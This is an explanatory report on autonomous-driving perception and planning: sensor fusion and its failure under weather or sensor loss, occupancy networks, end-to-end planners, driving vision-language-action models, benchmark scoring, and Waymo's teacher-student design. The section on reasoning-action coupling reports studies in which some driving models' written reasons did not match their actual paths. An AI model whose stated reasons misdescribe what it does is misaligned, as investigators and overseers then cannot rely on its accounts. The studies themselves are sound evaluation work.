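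Nobody has to label the distance of each pixel, because the loss compares the finished top-down map with the correct one and backpropagation adjusts the depth probabilities along with everything else. Philion and Fidler compared their camera network with a version of PointPillars that used one lidar scan. The camera network came closer to lidar on drivable ground, with an IoU of 71 per cent against 75, than on vehicles, with 32 against 44. A depth error of a metre or two has little effect on the map of a broad road surface, but it can shift a car so far that only half of it overlaps its true position.

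*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the grid instead of the pixels. Each cell in the 200 by 200 grid has its own learned query, similar to the object queries in DETR. To fill a cell, the program projects four points at different heights into the camera images, as DETR3D does with its predicted object centres. The query then uses attention to draw features from small regions around the projected points.

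Each query also uses the grid from the previous moment. The program first shifts the old grid to allow for the car's own movement, so that a parked van stays in the same cell. Another car crossing at 15 metres a second still moves about 15 cells in the half-second between labelled nuScenes frames. The network therefore computes, for each query, which other positions in the old grid to read.

BEVFormer needs no explicit depth estimate, but depth is still ambiguous. Points at 30 and 60 metres on the same line of sight land on the same pixel, so two queries may use much the same features, and later layers have to determine which cell the object is in. Past frames help because the car has moved since they were captured. In a test with the same detection head, a Lift-Splat grid had a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 0.397, BEVFormer without history 0.448, and BEVFormer with history 0.517. History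 accounted for more than half of the gain. It also cut the average velocity error from 0.80 to 0.39 metres a second and raised recall by more than 6 points on objects that were at least 60 per cent hidden.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Sensor fusion can happen at different points in the calculation. Early fusion combines data that are still close to raw, for example by attaching to each lidar point the colour or class of the matching pixel. Middle fusion merges the features computed by each sensor's backbone, before any bounding boxes are predicted. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges the resulting boxes.

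Late fusion is easy to inspect, and a failed camera can't affect the lidar's boxes. But Natan and Miura (2022) point out in *Towards Compact Autonomous Driving Perception with Balanced Learning and Multi-sensor Fusion* that it can lose useful information because the separate networks don't share features. For the pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, the camera detector might give the visible strip of coat a score of 0.3, and the lidar detector might give the few laser echoes the same score. A confidence limit of 0.5 would then remove both detections before the system could combine them.

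A weakness of early fusion is that it discards most of the camera data, keeping only the pixels that coincide with a lidar point. According to *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), these make up about 5 per cent of the camera features for a 32-beam lidar.

BEVFusion, by Liu and colleagues, is a standard example of middle fusion. One backbone processes the images and another the lidar points. A lift-and-splat step then moves the camera features into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. This step was at first the slowest part of the network, because six feature maps of 32 by 88 positions, with 118 possible distances per position, make about 2 million points per frame. Liu and colleagues cut it from over 500 milliseconds to 12, partly by calculating in advance which cell each point belongs to, since the cameras don't move relative to the car. The network then stacks the camera and lidar grids,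 and convolutional layers merge them and correct small misalignments. Separate heads predict the boxes and the road map. Radar features can be added to such a grid in the same way.

Liu and colleagues compared fused and single-sensor networks on nuScenes. The fused network reached an mAP of 66.4, compared with 57.6 for lidar alone and 33.3 for cameras alone. Most of the gain came on small and distant objects, which return few lidar echoes. In rain, fusion raised a lidar detector's score from 59.2 to 69.9.

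Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, trained BEVFusion in the usual way and then switched off one kind of sensor at a time. With all six cameras off, the score fell from 66.9 to 56.2. With lidar off, it fell to 0.0, well below the 33 one might expect from the cameras alone. The layers after the merge had learned only from grids that contained lidar features, so when the lidar half was empty, they could not turn the intact camera features into boxes.

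A second network also called BEVFusion, published in the same month, was meant to prevent this. In *BEVFusion*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier designs that used lidar points to look up image features and so produced nothing useful without lidar. They kept the camera branch independent of the lidar branch, yet Zhang and colleagues measured 0.0 for this network too. Independent branches aren't enough if the shared layers after them have never processed one branch alone. Liang and colleagues had a separate training procedure with simulated lidar faults, which seems to matter more than the architecture. When half of the objects returned no echoes, Zhang and colleagues' version scored 35.2. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists 50.3 for the network in a similar test, probably because that figure comes from a version trained on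 such faults.

Total lidar loss is easy to notice, and a car could switch to a separate camera network when it happens. Partial faults are harder to handle. When the lidar covered only part of its field of view, BEVFusion scored 20.2, worse than the 32.6 that Zhang and colleagues got from a detector with no lidar.

The obvious remedy is to leave out a sensor at random during training. On its own, this helped BEVFusion little. Its score without lidar rose to 12.1, but its score with all sensors dropped to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues did better by adding a second camera path that never uses lidar and training it first. A small router sets the mix of the two paths based on the lidar features, and another block scales the camera and lidar features before they are merged. This version scored 68.3 with all sensors and 32.8 without lidar, which is almost exactly what cameras achieve alone, and took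 only 0.05 milliseconds longer per frame.

### Occupancy networks

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels and predicts whether something fills each one, and if so, what. It can capture things that bounding boxes leave out, such as a digger's arm that reaches beyond any sensible box around the digger, or objects that aren't on the detector's list of categories, such as a mattress.

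*Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a widely used version of the task. Its nuScenes grid extends 40 metres from the car in each horizontal direction, and from 1 metre below to 5.4 metres above the origin of the car's coordinate system, in voxels 40 centimetres wide. Each voxel is occupied, free or unobserved, and occupied voxels also have a semantic class, such as "car" or "pavement". The usual score is mean IoU (mIoU), which is IoU computed on voxels instead of boxes and averaged over the classes.

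Labelling voxels by hand would take far too long, so programs build the labels from recorded lidar. A single scan is too sparse, and *SurroundOcc* (2023) reports that networks trained on single scans don't learn to predict dense occupancy. The programs therefore combine many scans, but a walking pedestrian would then appear as a long wall. Tian and colleagues avoid this by separating moving objects from the static scene. They combine the static points in fixed world coordinates. For each moving object, they collect the points inside its labelled box over time and place the combined shape where the object is at the moment being labelled. Points from unlabelled scans take the majority class of their nearest labelled neighbours, and a surface-fitting program fills the remaining holes.

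A voxel without points may be empty, or the laser may never have reached it. To tell these apart, the program traces the line from the sensor to every lidar point. It marks voxels along the line as free, the voxel at the end as occupied, and voxels that no line reaches as unobserved. It then compares the result with labelled camera images to trim objects that lidar noise has made too thick.

The resulting labels are useful but far from exact. Tian and colleagues checked them against image labels drawn by people, and the mIoU was 13.3 for a single scan and 58.5 after all the steps. An occupancy network therefore learns from labels that still contain many errors, especially at the edges of objects. Only the training recordings need lidar, so the finished network can run on cameras alone. This suits a company like Tesla, which sells cars without lidar and has presented its own occupancy network.

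Tian and colleagues added a "general object" label for objects without a class. Even if the network gives the mattress the wrong class, it can still mark the voxels as filled, and the planner can steer around them. But general objects are rare in the data, so the network has few examples to learn from. A plank 10 centimetres thick takes up only a quarter of a voxel's height and may be hard to separate from the road under it. A filled voxel also has no speed and isn't tied to a particular object unless the network predicts the speed and the object too, so occupancy works better as an addition to boxes than as a replacement.

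It also takes a lot of computation. A grid of 200 by 200 by 16 voxels has 640,000 cells, sixteen times as many as the flat grid. With a score for each of 17 classes and one for free space, the network outputs 11.5 million numbers per frame. Halving the voxels' size in each dimension multiplies the number of cells by eight. Tian and colleagues' labels for the Waymo Open Dataset use a grid of 1.3 billion 5-centimetre voxels, which covers a larger area.

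Most of those voxels contain air, and researchers have found several ways to use less memory and computation on them. Tian and colleagues' own network starts with a coarse representation and refines it. TPVFormer stores features on three perpendicular planes instead of in a full 3D grid, which here would mean 46,400 cells rather than 640,000. Other networks describe the scene as a collection of soft shapes, each with a position, size, orientation and class, and use a grid only at the last step. The shapes are ellipsoids in *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026), while *TFusionOcc* (2026) allows more varied forms. If 10,000 shapes were enough for a street and each took 28 numbers, the scene would take 280,000 numbers.

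### Lanes and road maps

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel or grid cell instead of drawing boxes. On a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, it produces a map of the road as the car drives, which helps where a stored map is missing or out of date. BEVFusion's map head makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, because a cell can be both drivable ground and part of a crossing.

Cameras alone scored an mIoU of 56.6 on this task, compared with 48.6 for lidar alone and 62.7 for the fused network. Cameras did better than lidar because paint is easier to find by colour than by shape. The fused network's IoU was 85.5 for drivable ground but only 52.0 for stop lines and 53.7 for lane dividers, where an error of one cell can miss the line. These scores are slightly inflated because the evaluation picks the best confidence threshold for each class after the fact.

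Sharing one network between tasks can also reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict both boxes and maps with fully shared BEV layers, the map score fell from 58.5 to 54.0. The score recovered to 58.4 when each task had its own BEV layers. Joint training also made BEVFormer's lane predictions slightly worse, although its vehicle detection improved.

### Fog, darkness and broken sensors

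Most robustness studies take recordings made in ordinary conditions and damage them with software. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), whose approach later studies followed, applied eight kinds of damage to nuScenes images at three levels of severity. Its "dark" setting multiplies image brightness by 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3, and its "crash" setting removes two, four or five of the six cameras. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested 16 kinds of damage to cameras, lidar or both, and found networks particularly vulnerable when both failed together. These results are *shown in research*. How the networks in commercial cars would score on such tests is *unknown*.

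Zhang and colleagues simulated weather at five levels of severity by degrading both the images and the lidar points. To simulate night, they changed only the images. The table gives mAP at the most severe level and when a sensor is lost completely.

| Condition | DETR3D (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
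| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Sun glare | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| All cameras lost | 0.0 | Unaffected | 56.2 |
| Lidar lost | Unaffected | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fusion helps most when one sensor still works well, as at night. In the heaviest rain, BEVFusion was barely better than lidar alone. At the second-worst level of snow, it scored 7.0, against 11.9 for lidar alone, which suggests that bad camera features were worse than none. *TFusionOcc* also supports this, as its network performed well when camera frames were lost but less well with motion blur, which produces inaccurate features instead of missing ones.

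Severity levels are filter settings chosen by researchers, not measurements of visibility, so the snow figures don't mean that a car is blind in a snowstorm. *RESBev* (2026), which uses ten kinds of damage, deliberately avoids levels that cause excessive drops in performance, on the grounds that they would make its conclusions less reliable. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it leaves out the conditions in which a car most needs to stop.

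Simulated darkness is also questionable, because it isolates the effect of light and misses everything else about driving at night. On real night scenes from nuScenes, Liu and colleagues found that a camera detector fell from 33.7 to 13.5 and a lidar detector from 62.8 to 35.4. Darkness doesn't affect lidar, so the night scenes must differ in other ways, perhaps in which objects appear and how far away they are. Results on the real scenes therefore combine the effect of darkness with the effects of these other differences.

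In *WeatherOcc3D*, Doruk and Hussein (2026) try to adapt the fusion to the weather. A network trained on images and text supplies cues about visibility and light, which are used to give more weight to cameras in clear daylight and to lidar on rainy nights. They also note that heavy rain or snow fills a lidar scan with false echoes, so neither sensor is a safe choice on a very wet night.

*OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of occupancy networks so far, with ten networks run on damaged nuScenes recordings. ALOcc was the best camera-only network on undamaged images, with an mIoU of 44.0. Averaged over three levels of severity, it scored 35.1 in fog, 27.7 with cameras missing, 24.2 in the dark and 9.6 in snow. STCOcc scored lower on undamaged images, at 41.7, but higher on average across all types of damage, so a ranking on clean data would have favoured the less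 robust network. SDGOcc, which also uses lidar, fell from 51.6 to 26.2 when cameras failed, even though its lidar data were untouched, whereas BEVFusion had kept most of its accuracy without cameras. Which sensor a fused network can do without evidently depends on its design and task.

Methods for coping with a missing camera can also raise the average score while lowering the score for pedestrians. *M²-Occ* (2026) adds such a method to the SurroundOcc network. With the rear camera missing, the method raised overall IoU from 23.5 to 27.9 per cent and the score for drivable ground from 28.1 to 34.2. But the score for pedestrians, already very low, fell from 8.7 to 6.0, and the score for traffic cones fell from 7.4 to 5.5. This is plausibly because roads continue from one camera's view into the next, so the network can fill them in, while a person standing in the gap doesn't appear in the neighbouring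 images at all.

A grid also depends on knowing exactly where each camera points. If a camera is misaligned by 1 degree, the grid places an object 50 metres away 87 centimetres to one side, almost two cells off. *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2025) added random noise to the camera parameters and recorded a performance loss of 21.9 per cent for ALOcc and 32.3 per cent for BEVDetOcc, an older design. A different way of moving image features into 3D reduced the losses to 3.3 and 7.3 per cent. Philion and Fidler had found that training with misaligned cameras helps when the misalignment is large, but somewhat reduces accuracy when the cameras are nearly right.

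Timing errors have a similar effect, because the car moves between readings. They matter even more to networks that forecast future occupancy from past frames. *FreeOcc* (2026) disturbed the timing and dropped 30 per cent of the frames, and in its example scenes the forecasts of two earlier networks broke into fragments and showed clusters of objects that weren't there.

Undamaged earlier frames do little to make up for a bad current frame in forecasting. When Zheng and colleagues damaged only the current frame, the accuracy of four forecasting networks fell by 17 to 23 per cent. Damaging the oldest frame that all four used lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent or less. The largest loss came from replacing the correct occupancy labels with another network's output as the starting point. GenieDrive, the most accurate of the forecasters, scored 42.6 with the correct labels, 23.4 with the output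 of a camera-and-lidar network, and 17.8 with that of a camera-only network.

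## What changes when perception and driving are trained as one network?

Any chain of separately trained networks can have the problem GenieDrive had, because each network learns from clean inputs but then receives the previous network's mistakes. Many developers now train the whole chain end to end instead. The loss measures errors in the driving output, usually a planned path, and backpropagation adjusts all the networks together.

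### A way of training, not a design

The term "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not whether they divide it into modules. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo made this point in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

Suppose a perception module with weights *w* turns sensor data into a description *z*, and a planner turns *z* into a path *τ*. The effect of the perception weights on the driving loss *L* is then a product of three factors:

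∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*τ* · ∂*τ*/∂*z* · ∂*z*/∂*w*

If any factor is zero, driving errors can't improve perception, and a list of boxes often makes one zero. Suppose the detector gives a half-hidden pedestrian a score of 0.3 and the program drops every box below 0.5. Raising the score to 0.31 leaves the list unchanged, so the last factor is zero and the detector learns nothing from the car's failure to brake. An embedding changes smoothly with the weights, so driving errors can be used to improve perception.

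A learned representation can also carry more information than a box, which has a position, a size, a heading, a class and perhaps a velocity. *Understanding AI* describes MoST, a Waymo research model that learns its own list of numbers for each object, and suggests that a pedestrian's list might encode the position of her head, arms and legs. That could help the planner tell whether she is about to step off the kerb, without an engineer having to decide in advance that her posture matters. But engineers can't read the list as easily as a box.

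### UniAD: five modules trained together

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a camera-based network that keeps the classical stages but connects them with queries instead of boxes. It starts from BEVFormer's top-down grid. A tracking module keeps one query for each road user from frame to frame and uses other queries to detect new ones. A mapping module has queries for lanes, dividers and crossings. The motion module uses the road-user and map queries to forecast several possible paths for each road user. An extra query represents the car itself, so the forecasts can include how others interact with it. An occupancy module predicts which grid cells each road user will fill. The planner combines the car's query with a command (left, right or straight on), uses the grid again and outputs a path.

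Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then everything together for twenty, because this was more stable than starting with all the modules at once. They also trained versions with some parts missing:

| Version | Average distance from the recorded path | Planned paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Planner, tracking, mapping and motion | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
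| All five modules | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All five tasks, but as separate heads on a shared backbone | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

The separate heads did worse than the planner alone, so sharing a backbone isn't enough. The planner also has to be able to use the other modules' outputs.

Part of the drop in collisions comes from a hand-written step that runs after the network and pushes the path away from cells that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that 7.8 per cent of UniAD's paths crossed a road boundary with this step, compared with 1.7 per cent without it, because the step accounts for other road users but not kerbs. Hu and colleagues list heavy computing needs as a limitation and report that most failures involve unusual cases such as large trucks and trailers.

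### EMMA: driving as text

Waymo researchers tried a much less divided design in *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning a small version of Gemini, Google's language model that also accepts images. EMMA receives camera images and, as text, a route command and the car's recent positions. It writes the car's positions for the next five seconds as pairs of coordinates in metres, to two decimal places. With a different prompt, the same network lists the objects around the car, giving each as seven numbers followed by a word such as "pedestrian".

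Like any language model, EMMA learns to predict the next piece of text. For planning, the correct text is where the car went next, so nobody has to label the data. Hwang and colleagues trained it on up to 203,000 hours of Waymo's driving, and the results were still improving when they used all of it. Training EMMA to predict paths, objects and road layout together improved its results on all three.

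On nuScenes, EMMA's paths were on average 0.32 metres from the recorded ones, and 0.29 metres after training on Waymo's own data. UniAD's released version, which is more accurate than the version in the original paper, averaged 0.66 metres.

Hwang and colleagues report that EMMA handles at most four frames and can't use lidar or radar. Testing it in simulation takes a lot of computing because the simulator has to generate camera images, and nothing guarantees that its planned path agrees with the objects it lists. A faster variant, without written reasoning, produces three outputs a second, so a car at 17 mph travels 2.5 metres between them. EMMA is *shown in research*, while Waymo's cars use a more divided design. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single network like EMMA is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

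### Vision-language-action models

Like EMMA, many research systems from 2025 and 2026 start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that can describe and reason about a scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs a driving action. Researchers hope that general knowledge from the internet will help in situations that driving recordings rarely contain, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash.

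In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language model reads the images and writes a short account of what the car should do and why. A diffusion decoder then turns random noise into a drivable path, removing a little of the noise at each step. AutoVLA, another such model, builds its path from a fixed set of small movements, which it generates one after another, as a language model generates words.

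Training usually continues in two stages after the VLM has learned from general images and text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded paths and written reasons. For Alpamayo-R1, software and people produced the reasons together. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can depend on how close the path is to the recorded one. NVIDIA also based the reward on a large reasoning model's feedback on the written reasons and on whether the reasons matched the path.

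Dinh (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, reports that writing out the reasoning causes most of the delay, although most of the text is routine. Handing the routine parts to a faster network made this step about four times as fast. *CoT4AD* (2025) uses intermediate reasoning in training but omits it when the car is driving, so an investigator would have no written reasoning to read after a crash.

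### Two ways to score a driver

The UniAD and EMMA results above are open-loop. The network receives a recorded scene and plans a path, and a program measures how far the path is from what the human driver did:

error = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ*‖

where *p*ₜ is the planned position at time *t* and *p*ₜ* the recorded one. The network's path never affects what happens next. In closed-loop testing, the car follows the path in a simulator, and the network has to deal with the consequences.

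The difference matters because small errors add up. A network that drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second would end a three-second open-loop test 30 centimetres off, and the next test would start again from the human's position. In a simulator, it would be 1.5 metres off after 15 seconds and might be on the pavement. Open-loop scores can also penalise good driving. If the human passed a stopped lorry on the left, an equally safe path on the right counts as a large error.

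In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results for seven networks. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score in simulation, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 metres, and the best driving score, 65.9. Across the seven networks, open-loop error and driving score were not significantly correlated, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation.

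Li and colleagues trained a small network on nuScenes that had no cameras and received only the car's motion and a route command. Its average error was 0.35 metres, against 0.46 for a version of UniAD whose planner also received the car's motion. EMMA's error of 0.32 metres is therefore only 3 centimetres lower than that of a network without cameras. About three-quarters of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before usually matches what the human driver did.

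Li and colleagues then blanked all the camera images in VAD, a network similar to UniAD. Its detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading, with the cameras working normally, raised the error to 3.2 metres. They conclude that the planning depends mainly on the car's own motion, which seems right for path error. But vision still mattered for safety, since blanking the images raised the collision rate from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and made more paths cross the road boundary.

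Newer open-loop scores try to measure safety directly. The NAVSIM benchmark follows a planned path for four seconds among recorded traffic and calculates

score = *N* · *D* · (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*) / 12

where *N* stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, *D* for staying on drivable ground, *T* for keeping enough time to a possible collision, *C* for comfort and *P* for progress. A serious violation of *N* or *D* sets the whole score to zero. Across eight networks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and driving in simulation. SafeDrive, which had the best collision figure, still dropped from third place to fifth.

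Closed-loop scores also have problems. Under the rules used for the seven networks, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each instance of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so two instances of slow driving lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (0.7² = 0.49). Simulated images also differ from real ones, and simulated drivers may behave oddly. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays real traffic around the simulated car, but the replayed drivers can't react to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as supporting evidence only, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator that reacts to the car.

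### Do the boxes and the reasons explain the driving?

The boxes a network displays or the sentences it writes explain a driving decision only if the planner used the information in them, so a network that produces them isn't necessarily easier to understand than one that outputs only a path. In UniAD, the planner also gets input directly from the bird's-eye-view grid, and Hu and colleagues show a case in which the path stayed sensible although tracking had missed objects. This is good for safety, but an investigator can't infer from a missing box that the planner had no information about the object.

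Written reasons raise the same problem. On Waymo's internal data, having EMMA produce reasons improved planning by 6.7 per cent, but writing them before the path rather than after it made no significant difference. Reasons written after the path can't have influenced it, so much of the benefit probably comes from what the model learned in training rather than from writing reasons while driving. For some of the training text, a program derived the stated decision, such as "brake", from the path the car later took.

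Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models by editing their reasons and generating the path again. For example, they might change a reason for stopping into a reason for driving on. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. To gauge the size of the remaining effect, they compared it with the effect of blanking the cameras.

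For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, while changing the text's meaning moved it only 3 per cent as much. ORION's design helps explain this, since its planner receives an embedding rather than the written words. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1 with additional reinforcement learning, responded more to meaning. Changing the decision in its text moved the end of the path 2.1 metres further than paraphrasing it did. Its written reasons therefore affect its driving, although the images affect it far more.

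Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited reasons matched their paths. When AutoVLA's reason included going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance. This may overstate the mismatch, because Alpamayo's reasons often describe a small nudge within the lane, and on a curved road the bend can shift the end of the path much further than the nudge does. Even so, a reader couldn't have used Alpamayo's stated direction to predict where the car would end up in these scenes.

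An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion using a different method. According to Manalu and colleagues, its models planned well without written reasoning or even images, but did worse without the other text they normally received. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. Its paths often improved even where a human annotator found the reasoning unchanged or worse.

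Foutter and colleagues nevertheless think that faithful reasoning is worth training for, especially in rare situations. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane once someone edits the tree out of the picture. They trained a second network to spot contradictions between scene, reasons and path, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. The resulting model responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing model to edited, unusual scenes. They point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could compute its path separately and still give reasons that fit it.

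An explicit rule is a more reliable way to let stated facts restrict the path. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) left a trained planner unchanged and had a VLM write a fact sheet for each scene, including the traffic light and the free distance ahead. Two learned components that read the sheet showed no detectable benefit from it. A hand-written check that removed any path contradicting the sheet, such as one crossing the stop line at a red light, raised the score on a set of hard scenes by 2.4 points.

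Every intervention by the check has a known cause, but the cause can be wrong. The VLM missed about a third of the red lights in real images. Jain and colleagues compared the check with a control that altered the same scenes without using the facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher, a difference that could be chance. With perfect facts it scored 3.6 points higher, which was statistically clear, so better perception would make the check more useful. A better way of choosing among paths and a memory of the previous plan raised the score by 10.6 points without any stated facts.

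### Modules or one network?

The main argument for modules is that engineers can test them separately. Understanding AI explains that Waymo's engineers know what each module is supposed to do. If they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether perception found them all. After a failure, a missing object suggests a perception fault, while a correct list of objects followed by a bad path suggests a planning fault. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, agrees that an explicit modular system was "so much easier to debug", but says Tesla moved away from it because human values proved hard to write into code.

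The argument against separate modules is that information gets lost between them. Hwang and colleagues write that experts design the interfaces between modules for the situations they expect, so the interfaces may work poorly in new ones. *MOJITO* (2026) objects even to learned embeddings, because information flows only from perception to planning. If a planning decision depends on whether a cyclist is looking over her shoulder, the planner can't send a request back to the perception module to check.

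Some evidence suggests that fewer hand-made stages can work better. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, which does without UniAD's separate perception tasks and their hand-drawn 3D labels. UAD ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD, and 0.43 per cent of its paths led to a collision at three seconds, compared with 0.71 per cent of UniAD's. The collision figures are from open-loop tests, but UAD also beat VAD by 41 points on long routes in a simulator.

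In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding perception tasks improved the planner. An experiment by Li and colleagues may explain the conflict. When they added a mapping task to a simple planner, the collision rate rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads but fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent in turns. Turns are only a small part of the test data, so the average got worse even though the network improved where driving is harder. A benchmark of mostly straight roads can therefore make perception tasks seem unhelpful.

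Joint training lets developers keep separate modules while passing rich information between them, but it weakens the case for testing each module alone. The boxes that engineers can read may all be correct while the embedding the planner uses lacks something important. Retraining one module can also change what its embeddings mean to all the others, so testing that module can't replace testing the whole car.

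## What has Waymo disclosed about its networks?

Waymo's published design lies between a chain of separate modules and a single network. It has three large neural networks, which Waymo trains together, and a separate layer that checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo was already calling this design the Waymo Foundation Model in October 2024 (Waymo, 2024). Most public information about its parts comes from the company's December 2025 post, and two disclosures in August 2026 added details about the computer in the car.

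### The Waymo Foundation Model

The sensor fusion encoder is the fast part of the model. According to Waymo, it combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, semantics (what things are and their state) and embeddings. The encoder is for scenes such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter," as Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI.

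Waymo uses the driving VLM for rare scenes that are hard to interpret. The model takes camera images as input, and Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire beside physically clear lanes. The encoder would correctly detect free space, while the VLM can supply a signal to turn around or take another route. Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial awareness, so the VLM only gives the rest of the system "hints". Waymo doesn't publish the VLM's latency.

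Both networks feed the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a map of the road and generates paths for the car. The decoder must weigh the VLM's signal against the encoder's. Training probably sets the balance, but Waymo hasn't explained what happens when the two signals conflict. The car also carries a stored high-definition map, in addition to the one the decoder produces, and Waymo treats it as one more input alongside the sensors. Comparing the two maps could reveal that roadworks have moved a lane, but it is unknown which map the system follows when they differ.

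Tsui's slides also list text prompts and the vehicle's own history among the inputs, and "rationales" among the outputs. A written rationale would interest a crash investigator, but the slides don't establish whether cars on the road write or store any. A rationale also might not explain the car's path, as the tests on other driving models showed.

Besides the embeddings, the model produces output that ordinary software can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of lanes. Waymo calls these structured representations and uses them to check the car's paths, run simulations efficiently and score the driving.

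### Large teachers and small students

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. This technique is called distillation.

Suppose a recording shows a woman pushing a bicycle. A human label may contain only the word "pedestrian". The teacher might give a probability of 0.70 to "pedestrian", 0.28 to "cyclist" and 0.02 to everything else, which also tells the student that the first two are easy to confuse here. A common loss for this kind of training is

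*L* = Σₖ *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

where *q*ₖ is the teacher's probability for class *k* and *p*ₖ the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree. A student that gave 0.98 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to each of the others would fit the human label almost perfectly but have a loss of 0.71. Waymo hasn't named the loss it uses, and a student that generates paths needs a different one.

Waymo adapts the Foundation Model into three teacher models. The Driver generates driving actions, the Simulator creates virtual traffic and sensor data, and the Critic looks for bad driving. Waymo then distils each teacher into a smaller student model, so the well-known diagram of the Foundation Model shows a larger model than any car carries. Waymo says the onboard networks mirror the Foundation Model's structure, but not how much accuracy they lose. In its engineers' STELLAR research, a small detector did better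 by imitating a large one than by learning from human labels alone. This offers some support for the method, though it doesn't mean the small detector is as good as the large one.

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers for training data, but it now has far more miles recorded by its own driverless cars. The Critic flags poor driving in the driverless recordings, Waymo generates better alternatives for the Driver to learn from, and the Critic then checks the result in simulation. Waymo also trains the Driver in simulation using reinforcement learning.

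Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver and the Critic both derive from the Foundation Model, so they could share a weakness. If neither recognises a person lying in the road, the Critic won't flag the mistake. Waymo also uses automatic labelling programs. A program that works on recordings can use later frames, in which the person may be much easier to identify. It is unknown how often this catches a mistake that the Critic missed.

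The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, is a simulator and is separate from the world decoder in the car, despite the similar name. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and it produces artificial camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. These simulations are useful tests of rare situations if the networks respond to generated data as they would to real data, but Waymo's introduction of the model includes no measurement of this.

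### The carTPU

In August 2026, Waymo presented its Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips, an annual processor conference. The chip does the early work on sensor data. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) is a live report of the talk. The reporter warned that the presentation was very fast and that the article probably had "quite a few misses", so individual figures from it may be wrong.

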